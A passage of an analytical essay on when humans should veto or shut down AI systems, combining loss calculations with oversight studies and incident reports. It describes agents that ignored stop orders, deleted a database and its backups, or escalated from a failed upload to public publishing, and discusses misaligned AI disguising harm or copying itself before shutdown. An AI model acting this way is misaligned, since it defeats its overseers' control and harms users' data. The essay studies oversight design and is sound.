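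The stricter principle stops more harmless actions. Suppose the machine in the worked example is dead 3% of the time, and that this accounts for 3 points of its 5% miss rate. If everyone treats its silence as a stop, it misses only 2% of dangers but stops 5% of harmless actions instead of 2%. With the machine alone in charge, the expected loss falls from 0.52 to 0.25. The change is no longer worthwhile once a false stop causes a loss of more than about 10.

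Some alarm designs reduce both missed stops and false stops. In *Probabilistic Analysis of Alarm Subsystems with Different Types of Human Interface*, Wang and Inagaki (1993) analyzed four designs and proved that the right combination of display and stopping policy gives the lowest probability of both errors. So a designer who accepts more false stops as necessary for safety may have chosen the wrong combination.

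The same choice arises when the missing signal would have come from a person. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto it before the computer goes ahead. If the supervisor is asleep, distracted or cut off from the network, the action is not carried out at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. People may describe both as human oversight, but they have opposite defaults.

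### How expensive a false stop can be

In the worked example, the human veto prevents an average loss of 0.40 per action by catching dangers the machine missed. It also adds a false stop in about 4.9% of actions. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a break-even loss of about 8 per false stop. If a false stop causes a greater loss than that, the veto does more harm than good, and the machine should decide alone.

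Letting the person override the machine's stops becomes worthwhile only at a much higher cost, about 101. Between 8 and 101, the best arrangement is to defer to the machine in both directions, which counts against the view that a veto is harmless by definition. Some real stops do have costs that high, depending on what the AI is doing.

The calculation so far treats the AI as a well-meaning but imperfect detector. Now suppose the AI is misaligned and always proceeds when its action is harmful. It misses 100% of dangers instead of 5%, so the person is the only protection left, and the break-even cost rises to about 165. Even a 10% chance of such an AI, with a 90% chance of the ordinary one, raises the break-even cost to about 24, roughly three times the original.

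This explains much of why the veto seems more valuable for AI than for a pressure valve. The person is no better at spotting danger, but the machine's "go" has become weaker evidence because there is now a second explanation for it.

These figures assume that 1% of actions are harmful, whether or not the AI is misaligned. A misaligned AI would probably attempt harmful actions more often. If it attempted them ten times as often, a 10% chance that the AI is misaligned would raise the break-even cost to about 174. But it might also disguise them well. If the person caught only 20% of its harmful actions instead of 80%, and it attempted them no more often than an ordinary AI, the figure would fall from 24 to about 12. So the case for the veto depends heavily on whether people can recognize the harm and on how likely misalignment is.

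### When the person misses what the machine misses

The weakest assumption in the example is that the errors are independent. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen define a common cause failure as several things failing for a shared reason, and warn that it can undo the benefit of a backup.

Engineers have tended to underestimate how often failures share a cause, even in simple equipment. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They recommended assuming that 11% to 20% of failures share a cause with another failure, depending on the type of equipment. An industry handbook from 2013 had used 5% to 7%. The rates varied greatly between installations, and some types of equipment had no shared failures at some installations.

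A person and an AI can fail together if they rely on the same information, much as two valves can fail together from the same corrosion. A supervisor who reads only the agent's own summary of a planned action will tend to miss whatever the summary leaves out. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado had the same problem, because they judged the aircraft largely by their own system's classification.

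THERP, a method from the nuclear industry, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It adjusts the chance of a human error for its dependence on an earlier one, using five levels from zero to complete dependence. The table applies THERP's equations to the worked example, treating the machine's miss as the earlier error.

| Dependence | Chance that the person misses a danger the machine has missed | Expected loss if either can stop | Break-even cost of a false stop |
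|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 20% | 0.17 | 8.2 |
| Low | 24% | 0.19 | 7.8 |
| Moderate | 31% | 0.23 | 7.1 |
| High | 60% | 0.37 | 4.1 |
| Complete | 100% | 0.57 | None |

At complete dependence, the person never catches anything the machine has missed and adds only false stops. The expected loss is then higher than the 0.52 for the machine alone, so removing the veto would reduce it. The rows in between are approximate. The equations were made for successive human actions, and Yang and Park have since set out to revise them in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*.

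Low or moderate dependence does little damage, so a supervisor who shares some of the AI's blind spots can still be well worth having. At high levels of dependence, the veto becomes a formality. Giving the supervisor a separate source of information does more to keep the veto useful than telling them to be more careful. Petrov had such a source in 1983, when ground radar did not confirm the satellite warning.

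### When stopping is the dangerous choice

The rule of letting either party trigger protection depends on everyone knowing which act is protective. During a takeoff, the protective act can change within seconds. If an engine fails early, the pilot should brake. If it fails above a certain speed, called V1, there may not be enough runway left to stop, so the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has only a second or two to recognize the alert, decide whether to stop and, if so, start braking.

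Inagaki modeled this decision by comparing expected losses, allowing for false alerts and for pilots who misread the situation or hesitate. The pilot should have authority at speeds far below V1. The computer should have it close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate, because deciding late can be worse than promptly continuing or rejecting the takeoff. At speeds in between, who should have authority depends on the circumstances.

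The earlier paper *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation* (Inagaki, 1995) reached a similar conclusion about large industrial systems. It showed that always leaving control with the human is unwise, using an analysis that allowed for people who distrust the warning system or misread the situation, and for changes in the process over time. So it does matter who decides, at least when one party is too slow, as when a veto takes ten seconds and the action takes two.

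A clearer display could reduce the problem. Pilots who see "engine failure" have to work out whether to stop or go, and Inagaki proposed replacing that message with a direct instruction to go or abort. But in experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with the new display alone than when authority shifted between pilot and computer.

Aircraft designers suppress some alarms that might make a crew stop after V1, the speed beyond which they should continue the takeoff. If a sensor detects an engine fire during takeoff, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft has reached 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed. Silencing a fire alarm in a factory would be a reckless override, but here it keeps the crew from wrongly thinking they should brake.

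The simple rule also doesn't fit the 737 MAX accidents. Pushing the nose down can protect the aircraft, so letting either party trigger it would have let MCAS act on one faulty sensor. But an unnecessary push could destroy the aircraft, which makes S about as large as H and puts the threshold near 50%. A single unconfirmed reading is weak grounds for an action that the pilots can't easily reverse.

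At Überlingen, the controller and TCAS called for conflicting protective acts. A rule that favors protection over continuing doesn't resolve such a conflict, so regulators had to decide who takes priority.

### Too many vetoes

Giving one person a veto is different from giving one to everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyze groups in which any member can act without the others' consent. Everyone in their model wants what is best for all, but each misjudges the value of the action by a random amount, so the most optimistic member determines whether it happens. The larger the group, the more likely someone is to overestimate a bad idea enough to go ahead with it.

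The same mathematics applies in reverse when any member can block an action. The most pessimistic member then decides, and the group rejects too many good ideas. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interests, but others may reflect honest disagreement about what is best.

Suppose an action's true benefit equals the typical error in people's estimates of it (one standard deviation). A single person with a veto blocks it about 16% of the time. If four people each have a veto, the chance that at least one blocks it is about 50%, and with ten people it is 82%. This happens even if nobody is biased or unusually cautious.

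In the worked example, adding a second person with a veto reduces the expected loss from 0.17 to 0.13, because the two catch more dangers between them. Adding a third raises it to 0.16. With fifteen people, the loss is 0.54, slightly worse than leaving the machine alone. This assumes that a false stop still causes a loss of only 1; if the loss is larger, the best number of vetoes is smaller.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that group members share their information before anyone acts. If they can't, each should consider what would follow if their own opinion were decisive. A veto changes the outcome only if no one else objects, and being the only objector is some evidence of being too pessimistic. Members would then veto only when the action looks clearly bad, and would apply a stricter test in larger groups.

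A majority vote also removes most of the bias in their model. In the worked example, a majority vote of the machine and two people is a mistake when false stops cause little loss, giving an overall loss of 0.56. But if each false stop adds a loss of 20, the majority vote gives an overall loss of 0.65, compared with 0.90 for the machine alone and 1.47 if either the machine or one person can stop the action.

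One objection to this is that many people who acted alone against the views of their peers turned out to be right, including Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* raises this objection and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and suggest that societies may have pressured dissenters so much that some extra boldness was useful.

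That last reply matters for vetoes too. If people who hold a veto are reluctant to object alone, they will use it less often than in the model, and giving a few more people a veto could make up for some of that reluctance.

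## When does stopping an AI do harm?

The worked example assumed that a false stop does little harm, with a loss of 1, and that a justified stop does none. Both assumptions may be roughly right for an AI that sorts emails. But switching off an AI that controls a city's water pumps could leave people without water, whether or not the AI was about to do something worse.

If stopping causes the same loss S in every case, the rule becomes simpler. Continuing still has an expected loss of p × H, where p is the chance of danger and H is the loss from a missed stop. Stopping now has a certain loss of S, so it is the better choice only when:

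p > S / H

With the example's values of 1 for S and 1,000 for H, the threshold is still about 0.1%. But if stopping does as much harm as the danger itself, stopping isn't justified however likely the danger is. Under the earlier formula, the threshold in that case was 50%.

### What a safe stop requires

A veto is cautious only if stopping leads to a safe state. Such a state must exist, the system must be able to reach it before the harm occurs, and the state must remain safe until people can repair the system or take over its work. An elevator stuck between floors is safe for an hour, but much less safe after a day. At Chernobyl a safe state existed, but the control rods that should have shut the reactor down probably made the power surge worse.

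Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can respond to a fault by halting, as a factory press can. They call it fail-operational if it has to keep working despite the fault, as an airliner's flight controls and a patient's ventilator must.

Whether it is safe to switch something off also depends on who is ready to take over. A pilot can disconnect the autopilot in level flight without much danger because the pilot is there to fly the aircraft. A nurse can disconnect a faulty ventilator if a colleague is ready with a hand-squeezed breathing bag. Either act could be fatal if nobody were there to take over.

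An AI driving a car or flying an aircraft can't safely just stop controlling it, so Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, treat shutdown as a kind of handoff. They suggest testing whether the system ends up in a state from which a human controller can proceed safely. A shutdown method that passes this test for one driver may fail for a room of air traffic controllers, who would also have to coordinate with each other as they took over.

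### When a car should stay still

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, but hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the next few seconds from the investigation Cruise commissioned. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later it began to move again and dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It might have continued for 100 feet if the software had not detected a slipping wheel and stopped the car. The software never recognized that a person was underneath.

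The car was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition, the industry's term for a stable stopped position that reduces the risk of a crash. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software either kept the car in place after a collision or pulled it over out of traffic, depending on the type of collision. It wrongly classified this one as a side impact, so it pulled the car over. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving by then.

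Cruise cars had repeatedly blocked traffic in the months before, and Koopman suspects that public criticism influenced the design. He argues that a car should wait briefly for remote help after a collision, even if this holds up other drivers. Cruise changed the software so that the car would have stayed where it was, and recalled 950 units. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

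The rarity of such accidents helps explain why nobody had corrected the fault. The investigators' report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, describes the accident as the company's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. A company can test ordinary stops every day and still know little about how its system will stop after an unusual event.

### When a car should not stay still

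On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo driverless taxis stopped in intersections and traffic lanes.

The cars could treat an intersection with a dark signal as a four-way stop. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car would sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that its choice was safe. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during early deployment. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

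City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) puts Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet at about 1,000 cars, so some cars must have stopped more than once, though some accounts treat the number of stoppages as a number of cars.

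SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes before reaching the company. Even when a call got through, remote staff were sometimes unable to move a stalled car, according to the fire department's deputy chief of operations (KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* covers the hearing).

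A request for human confirmation seems harmless when one car makes it on a quiet street. But the power cut made hundreds of cars need help at about the same time, while the number of people who could give it stayed much the same. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith adds that stalled cars blocked each other, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. He also argues that a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, should not count as having reached a minimal risk condition.

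Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to their depots in waves. Pulling over was the right choice here, though it had been the wrong one for the Cruise car. Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should leave fewer cars stuck, but people will also check fewer of the cars' decisions.

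A parked car may not stay safe for long. During holiday traffic in early July 2026, idling Waymo cars ran out of battery and blocked San Francisco streets for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). A car with a charged battery can move out of the way of an ambulance, but someone has to tow it once the battery is empty.

The best time to stop an AI may be before trouble starts. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its San Francisco service on 18 November 2026, after cars had already become stuck on flooded streets. The following Monday, it paused rides across the Bay Area ahead of more storms, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Some of the second pause may have been unnecessary, but it kept the cars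 in depots, away from floodwater.

### When every part protects itself

The power grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. The collapse took less than 90 seconds and left more than 50 million people without electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

A generator can be damaged if the grid voltage rises too high, so it has protection that disconnects it. Disconnection is a safe state for the generator, but it then no longer helps control the voltage, and the lines it was feeding carry less power, which tends to raise their voltage. Other generators may then reach their own limits and disconnect too.

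ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission operators, published an investigation by a panel of 49 experts. Its briefing lists three large losses of generation within 20 seconds: 355 megawatts at 12:32:57, 727 at 12:33:16 and 928 a second later. Together they were about 8% of the demand Spain was supplying at the time. High voltage then caused a cascade of disconnections.

The panel found that the blackout had many interacting causes, including oscillations on the grid and gaps in voltage control, so the automatic disconnection of generators to prevent damage was only part of the explanation. Modern Power Systems, describing the panel's earlier factual report, says that overvoltage protection caused some of the disconnections at 12:33:17 but that the cause of most was then unknown. The later cascade is a clearer example of protection making things worse.

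The grid also had an automatic defense that disconnects customers when generation is too low. It operated in both countries but could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Cutting off customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further. Restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation.

Stopping an AI could do harm when many owners run copies of the same model and switch them off at once. If one copy behaves strangely, its owner may sensibly switch it off. But if a thousand owners see the same warning and do the same within a minute, the combined effect could be much worse than any of them expected. The remaining copies would also have to take on more work, possibly in conditions nobody has tested.

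Critch and Krueger use a power grid to argue that an AI can defer to people too much. They imagine a powerful AI that manages a city's electricity and lets one person decide whether to shut it down. That person might be mistaken, malicious or deceived, and a bad decision could cause many people to suffer or die.

Requiring a second person to agree would guard against this, but more necessary stops would be missed. It might be better to let any operator on duty switch the grid from the AI to conventional controls, and to require two people to agree before anyone shuts off both. The first operator could then act quickly without blacking out the city. This works only if the conventional controls are still in place and can handle the load.

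### Stopping an agent halfway

Suppose an AI agent is moving a company's customer records to a new system. It closes the old system to new orders, copies the records, and then opens the new one. Stopping the agent before it begins does almost no harm. Stopping it during the copying leaves the company unable to take orders, and stopping it after the new system has opened has little effect. A supervisor who sees only that the agent is "working" can't tell how much harm a stop would do.

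Stopping halfway is sometimes better than finishing. If the agent is copying the records to a place where strangers can read them, every extra minute exposes more of them. The supervisor needs to know what the agent has already changed, what it would do next, and how to reverse both.

Restarting can also do harm. If an agent has paid 250 of 400 invoices when someone stops it, a replacement that starts from the beginning will pay those 250 twice. Programmers try to avoid this by making each step safe to repeat, for example by giving every payment a unique number that the bank will accept only once.

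An agent may also have handed off work that continues after it stops. It could have started other agents, placed orders with suppliers, or scheduled an ordinary program to delete old files at midnight. Switching off the agent at 6 p.m. doesn't cancel the deletion. Critch and Krueger raise a more worrying possibility, in which a powerful misaligned system makes and runs copies of itself before the shutdown. Its operators would see the original stop and might think they were safe.

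A late stop can be the worst option because the right decision can change while a person is still making it, as it can for the pilot close to takeoff speed. The coding agent that deleted a production database and its backups took about nine seconds, less time than most people would need to read a warning and find the right button. Someone who pressed it after five seconds might have saved some of the data. But if the remaining steps were going to restore a working system, stopping then could have left it broken.

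### An AI that becomes too costly to switch off

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give a mathematical account of what it would take for shutdown to remain harmless. They call an agent cautious if people can always shut it down without being worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline. If U is how well things go for the person and S = 0 means that the agent has shut down (S is not the loss from stopping here), the condition is:

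E[U given a forced shutdown, S = 0] ≥ 0

Their definition of shutdown requires any agents the system has created to stop as well, so a system that switches itself off while those agents keep running does not count as shut down.

The condition closes a loophole that lets a harmful AI stay on without disobeying a shutdown order. Suppose an AI reorganizes a hospital's schedules so thoroughly that nobody else can understand them. Never having used the AI would have had a value of 0, but switching it off now has a value of −100. If the AI then starts doing harm with a value of −50, a sensible person still won't order it to shut down, because −50 is better than −100.

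Carey and Everitt prove that a cautious agent is beneficial on average if it also obeys shutdown requests and ensures that people ask for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse. Such an agent stops whenever stopping is better, so the result is at least as good as always stopping, which has a value of at least 0 because the agent is cautious. In the hospital example, a cautious AI would not have lowered the value of shutdown to −100, so the person could have stopped it and returned to 0.

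Shutdown can be beneficial on average and still cause a rare disaster. If shutdown has a value of +2 in 99% of situations and −100 in the other 1%, the average is +0.98 and the agent still counts as cautious. A power grid operator would probably also want a limit on how bad the worst cases can be.

The definition is also hard to apply, because it depends on what people really value, and nobody can write it all down. Carey and Everitt point to training methods that favor small or reversible effects as a partial substitute. These methods would discourage the AI from deleting the old schedules, without anyone having to calculate the value of a well-run hospital. They might also discourage some large changes that people want.

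Stopping an AI can become this harmful even if the AI isn't scheming. The hospital itself could discard the old schedules because the new ones worked well.

### How dependence raises the cost

Suppose a company has an AI that processes 2,000 orders a day. In the first year, the staff who used to do the work are still there and could handle all 2,000. By the third year, most have left, and the rest can handle only 400. A one-day stop would delay no orders in the first year but 1,600 in the third, even if the AI has not changed.

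This also changes when it makes sense to use the veto. Suppose the loss from stopping rises from 1 in the first year to 100 in the third, while the loss from a missed danger stays at 1,000. The chance of disaster that justifies a veto then rises from 0.1% to 10%. A supervisor who sees a 5% chance of disaster should stop the AI in the first year but let it run in the third. The company has raised this threshold by making it more harmful to stop the AI, even though no one decided to accept more risk.

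People lose skills as well as jobs when an AI takes over their work. Someone who has watched an AI run a chemical plant for three years may know the manual procedures but have little practice using them, and a newer colleague may never have run the plant without it. If the AI is then stopped, staff might manage the first hour, but serious problems could appear on the second or third day as they tire and mistakes build up.

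Whole cities could come to depend on driverless cars. Smith notes that a federal advisory committee recommended in 2024 that planners consider the loss of skills or labor needed for evacuations. If many residents no longer own a car or know how to drive, pausing the robotaxis before a wildfire could strand those residents. Leaving the robotaxis running could also be dangerous, since they might freeze and block the roads.

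Companies might not use a kill switch even if it works. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, told Hall that companies' incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch", because a shutdown would hurt their competitiveness and operations. A company that stops its AI suffers this harm at once, while much of the harm from failing to stop it may fall on other people. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and advises organizations to plan for one.

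Keeping a manual process available is also expensive. A company that retains enough staff to process all 2,000 orders by hand has lost much of the reason for using AI. It might instead keep enough people to handle the most urgent orders and accept that a stop will delay the rest.

### Designing a better stop

The cheapest improvement is to offer more than one kind of stop. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that a kill switch should be a set of actions that can "stop, isolate, and safely degrade" a system. For an agent, they might look like this:

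| Action | What the agent can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block new tasks | Finish the tasks it has started | A harmful task may run to the end |
| Block outside effects | Read information and give advice | Work it has handed to others continues |
| Suspend it | Nothing, but its working memory remains | Half-finished changes stay half-finished |
| Cut the power | Nothing, and its working memory may be lost | People may not know what was unfinished |

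A supervisor who is unsure can try one of the milder actions first, which makes the veto less harmful and easier to justify. But an AI that is deliberately doing harm could use the extra time to finish what it is doing or copy itself. So the milder actions shouldn't depend on the AI's cooperation. A separate, simpler program could block its access to payments or databases, and the people in charge should still be able to cut the power.

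Systems that wait for a person's answer also need a sensible way to wait. Critch and Krueger describe Electric Elves, an assistant that researchers at the University of Southern California used for six months to schedule meetings and order meals. Its underlying model weighed how good each party's decision was likely to be against the chance of getting an answer in time and the harm from delay. A robotaxi using a similar calculation could pull into a side street when the queue for remote help grew too long.

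Backups and rollback reduce the harm of stopping an agent by letting people undo what it did. Many databases can group changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. If someone stops the agent halfway through a transaction, the database returns to its earlier state. This doesn't work for an email that someone has already read, or for goods that have left the warehouse.

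The backup also has to be stored where the agent can't change or delete it. In the nine-second deletion, the agent could delete the backups as easily as the database. A backup from last night may contain mistakes the agent made last week, so organizations need older copies and a record of what the agent changed.

Nitzberg suggested to Hall that a system should run only while it keeps receiving a signal. Each chip in a data center would need a message from the authorities every minute and would stop operating without one. An AI could not keep running just by blocking an order to stop, and a broken connection would halt the system instead of leaving it out of control.

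The disadvantage is that chips would sometimes stop when nothing was wrong. If each chip were sent one message a minute and one in a million failed to arrive, each chip would stop about once every two years, and a data center with 100,000 chips would have about 144 false stops a day. Waiting for three missed messages in a row would prevent nearly all of these if the failures were independent, but it would also let a dangerous system run two minutes longer.

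A failure that stops many chips at once is a greater problem. If a storm or cyberattack disabled the sender, every chip that needs its signal to keep running would stop within minutes, perhaps when hospitals and emergency services needed them most. Having several independent senders would help. Systems that have to keep working could also switch to conventional controls when the signal is lost, before their chips stop.

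These designs are of little use if nobody can do the AI's work after it is stopped. An organization can test this by switching off its AI on a quiet day and measuring how long the staff take to regain control, how much of the work they can do and how many mistakes they make. The drill is disruptive, and a power grid operator might have to run it on a simulator first. But it gives the supervisor a realistic estimate of the loss from stopping, which they would otherwise have to guess during an emergency.

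## Do people use a veto well?

The worked example assumed that a person misses 20% of harmful actions and stops 5% of harmless ones. Evidence from 2026 suggests that people supervising AI agents do stop about 5% of harmless actions, but miss far more than 20% of harmful ones. People who overrule predictions have a different weakness. In a study of bail decisions, most judges did worse when they overrode an algorithm than if they had followed it.

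### Approving almost everything

Claude Code is a programming agent made by Anthropic. Until August 2026, it asked the user to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests.

That figure alone doesn't show that people were careless. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect supervisor approves 99 and refuses one. But the figure does limit how common false stops can be, because people who refuse only 3% of requests can't be wrongly refusing more than 3%.

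To measure how often people fail to stop a command they should refuse, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, which reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands and did no worse in longer sessions.

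Anthropic was making the case for its own product, since the classifier is now the default on most of its plans. The testers also had none of their own files at stake. People protecting their own database might read more carefully, or they might be busier and read less. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those using the classifier. But users chose their own settings, so some of that gap may come from differences in their work.

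The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions and that the classifier is the better solution, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with danger, but they suggest that people read a plan more closely than they read one command in a long series.

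### When people do better

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* measured both kinds of error in its experiment with a scripted day of 18 actions. One group of 34 participants had to approve or refuse every action. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond their goals, missing about 40%, and allowed 94.1% of the required ones, wrongly stopping about 6%.

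Some of those misses were mild. Thirty of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travelers would welcome. Twelve let it read private messages, and seven let it announce publicly that the user was traveling. Without the phone call, the miss rate falls to 32%.

These participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, and the set-up probably explains much of the difference. They read plain descriptions of what each action would do, while the testers read commands. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so there was often something to refuse. They also spent less than two and a half minutes in total deciding on the whole day's actions. Supervising a good agent is more like Anthropic's test, because the better the agent behaves, the longer a supervisor goes without seeing anything worth refusing.

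Another group of 35 wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was working. When the agent asked about an overreaching action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. After statistical adjustment, this group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group without rules. Both groups reported a high sense of control, so a supervisor's sense of control is poor evidence that the veto is working.

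### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users often stop approving actions one by one and step in only when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

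Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but users seem to interrupt mostly to steer the agent. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, followed at 17% by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive. Danger is not among the five most common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented damage. The interruption rate is therefore a poor measure of how many harmful actions people would catch. The longest turns also now last more than 45 minutes, which is a long time to watch for a harmful action that probably won't happen.

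People who review an agent's code carefully don't always review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code later won't reveal it. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely to approve actions this way, perhaps because the heaviest users of agents both hear about more incidents and face more approval requests. The survey relied on self-reports, and its sample was not representative.

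The approval requests themselves are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and the files they work on, and finds that weak user review was a factor in 105. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request did not make clear what the action would do. Someone who approves "python3 setup.py", for example, is agreeing to run whatever that script contains.

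### Trusting the machine's answer

People miss stops because of automation bias as well as fatigue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. People may overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, or follow the system's advice when it is wrong. The bias varies in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

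*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, describes several relevant trials. In one, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases, some of which came with advice from an AI that made systematic errors. This advice lowered their accuracy from 73% to about 62%, and visual explanations of the AI's output did not remove the effect. The clinicians could reject the advice without penalty, but on average they would have been more accurate if they had not seen it.

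In two other trials, doctors working with an AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone. If the doctors had been good at telling its mistakes from its correct answers, they should have done better with it than it did alone. So a person can be a weak check on a good system as well as on a bad one, although a weak check does less harm when the system is good.

The design of the veto may make this worse. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) distinguish people who contribute to a decision as it develops from people who can only approve or halt the finished result. They argue that people in the second role are especially prone to automation bias, to fatigue, and to lacking the courage to halt work that everyone else expects to go ahead. Their argument is theoretical, but it fits the gap between rejected plans and rejected commands in Claude Code.

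### Stops that failed or came too late

When Summer Yue's agent began deleting a real inbox, Yue noticed the danger and objected at once. Willison (2026) reproduces the messages, in which Yue asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then ordered it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, more forcefully each time. The agent kept issuing commands to delete old mail. Yue had earlier tried the same instructions on a small practice inbox, where they worked well.

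The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists only one press report, and the details come from Yue's own account. Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight: the person must understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgment, have the power to intervene, and want what the oversight is meant to achieve. By that account, Yue seems to have met every condition except the power to intervene by 6:01.

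A veto during the nine-second database deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, would have been useless. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent did all the damage with a single request to the company's cloud provider. The provider carried it out without further human approval, and the outage lasted 30 hours. A person could have prevented the loss only by vetoing the request before the agent sent it, or by never giving the agent access.

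A third case is less certain. The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, a security blog post, describes an accident on 19 July 2026 at the Mythic Society, a heritage organization in Bengaluru. A director had asked Claude Code to delete some temporary files. The agent wrote a command that appeared to apply only to those files, but a mistake in its quotation marks made it apply to every file the agent had permission to delete. The deletion ran for about four minutes. The agent reportedly recognized the problem and tried twice to stop the deletion, but an automatic safety check blocked both attempts because they looked like interference with running work. The director then shut the system down by hand. The society lost roughly 15% of its archive.

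The post relies on the director's own account, so the details may be wrong. If they are right, the safety check allowed the harmful act and then overrode the protective one, and the only safeguard that worked was a person with a separate way to shut the system down. An ordinary user who had seen the original command might well have approved it.

A refusal can also fail because it applies to only one step. Someone who refuses a command without explaining the objection may soon receive another request to do the same thing in a worse way. In an internal case Anthropic describes, an agent tried to upload a report to a company drive, and when the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public website. The classifier caught the second attempt. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They recommend that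 permission systems distinguish refusing a single action from ruling out a whole approach.

### Overruling a prediction

All this evidence concerns people who intervene too little. Studies of prediction algorithms often find the opposite problem.

Some American judges see an algorithm's recommendation when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The algorithm estimates the risk of misconduct, such as missing a court date, and judges are free to ignore its recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measures whether judges' overrides improved the decisions. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers developed statistical methods to address this.

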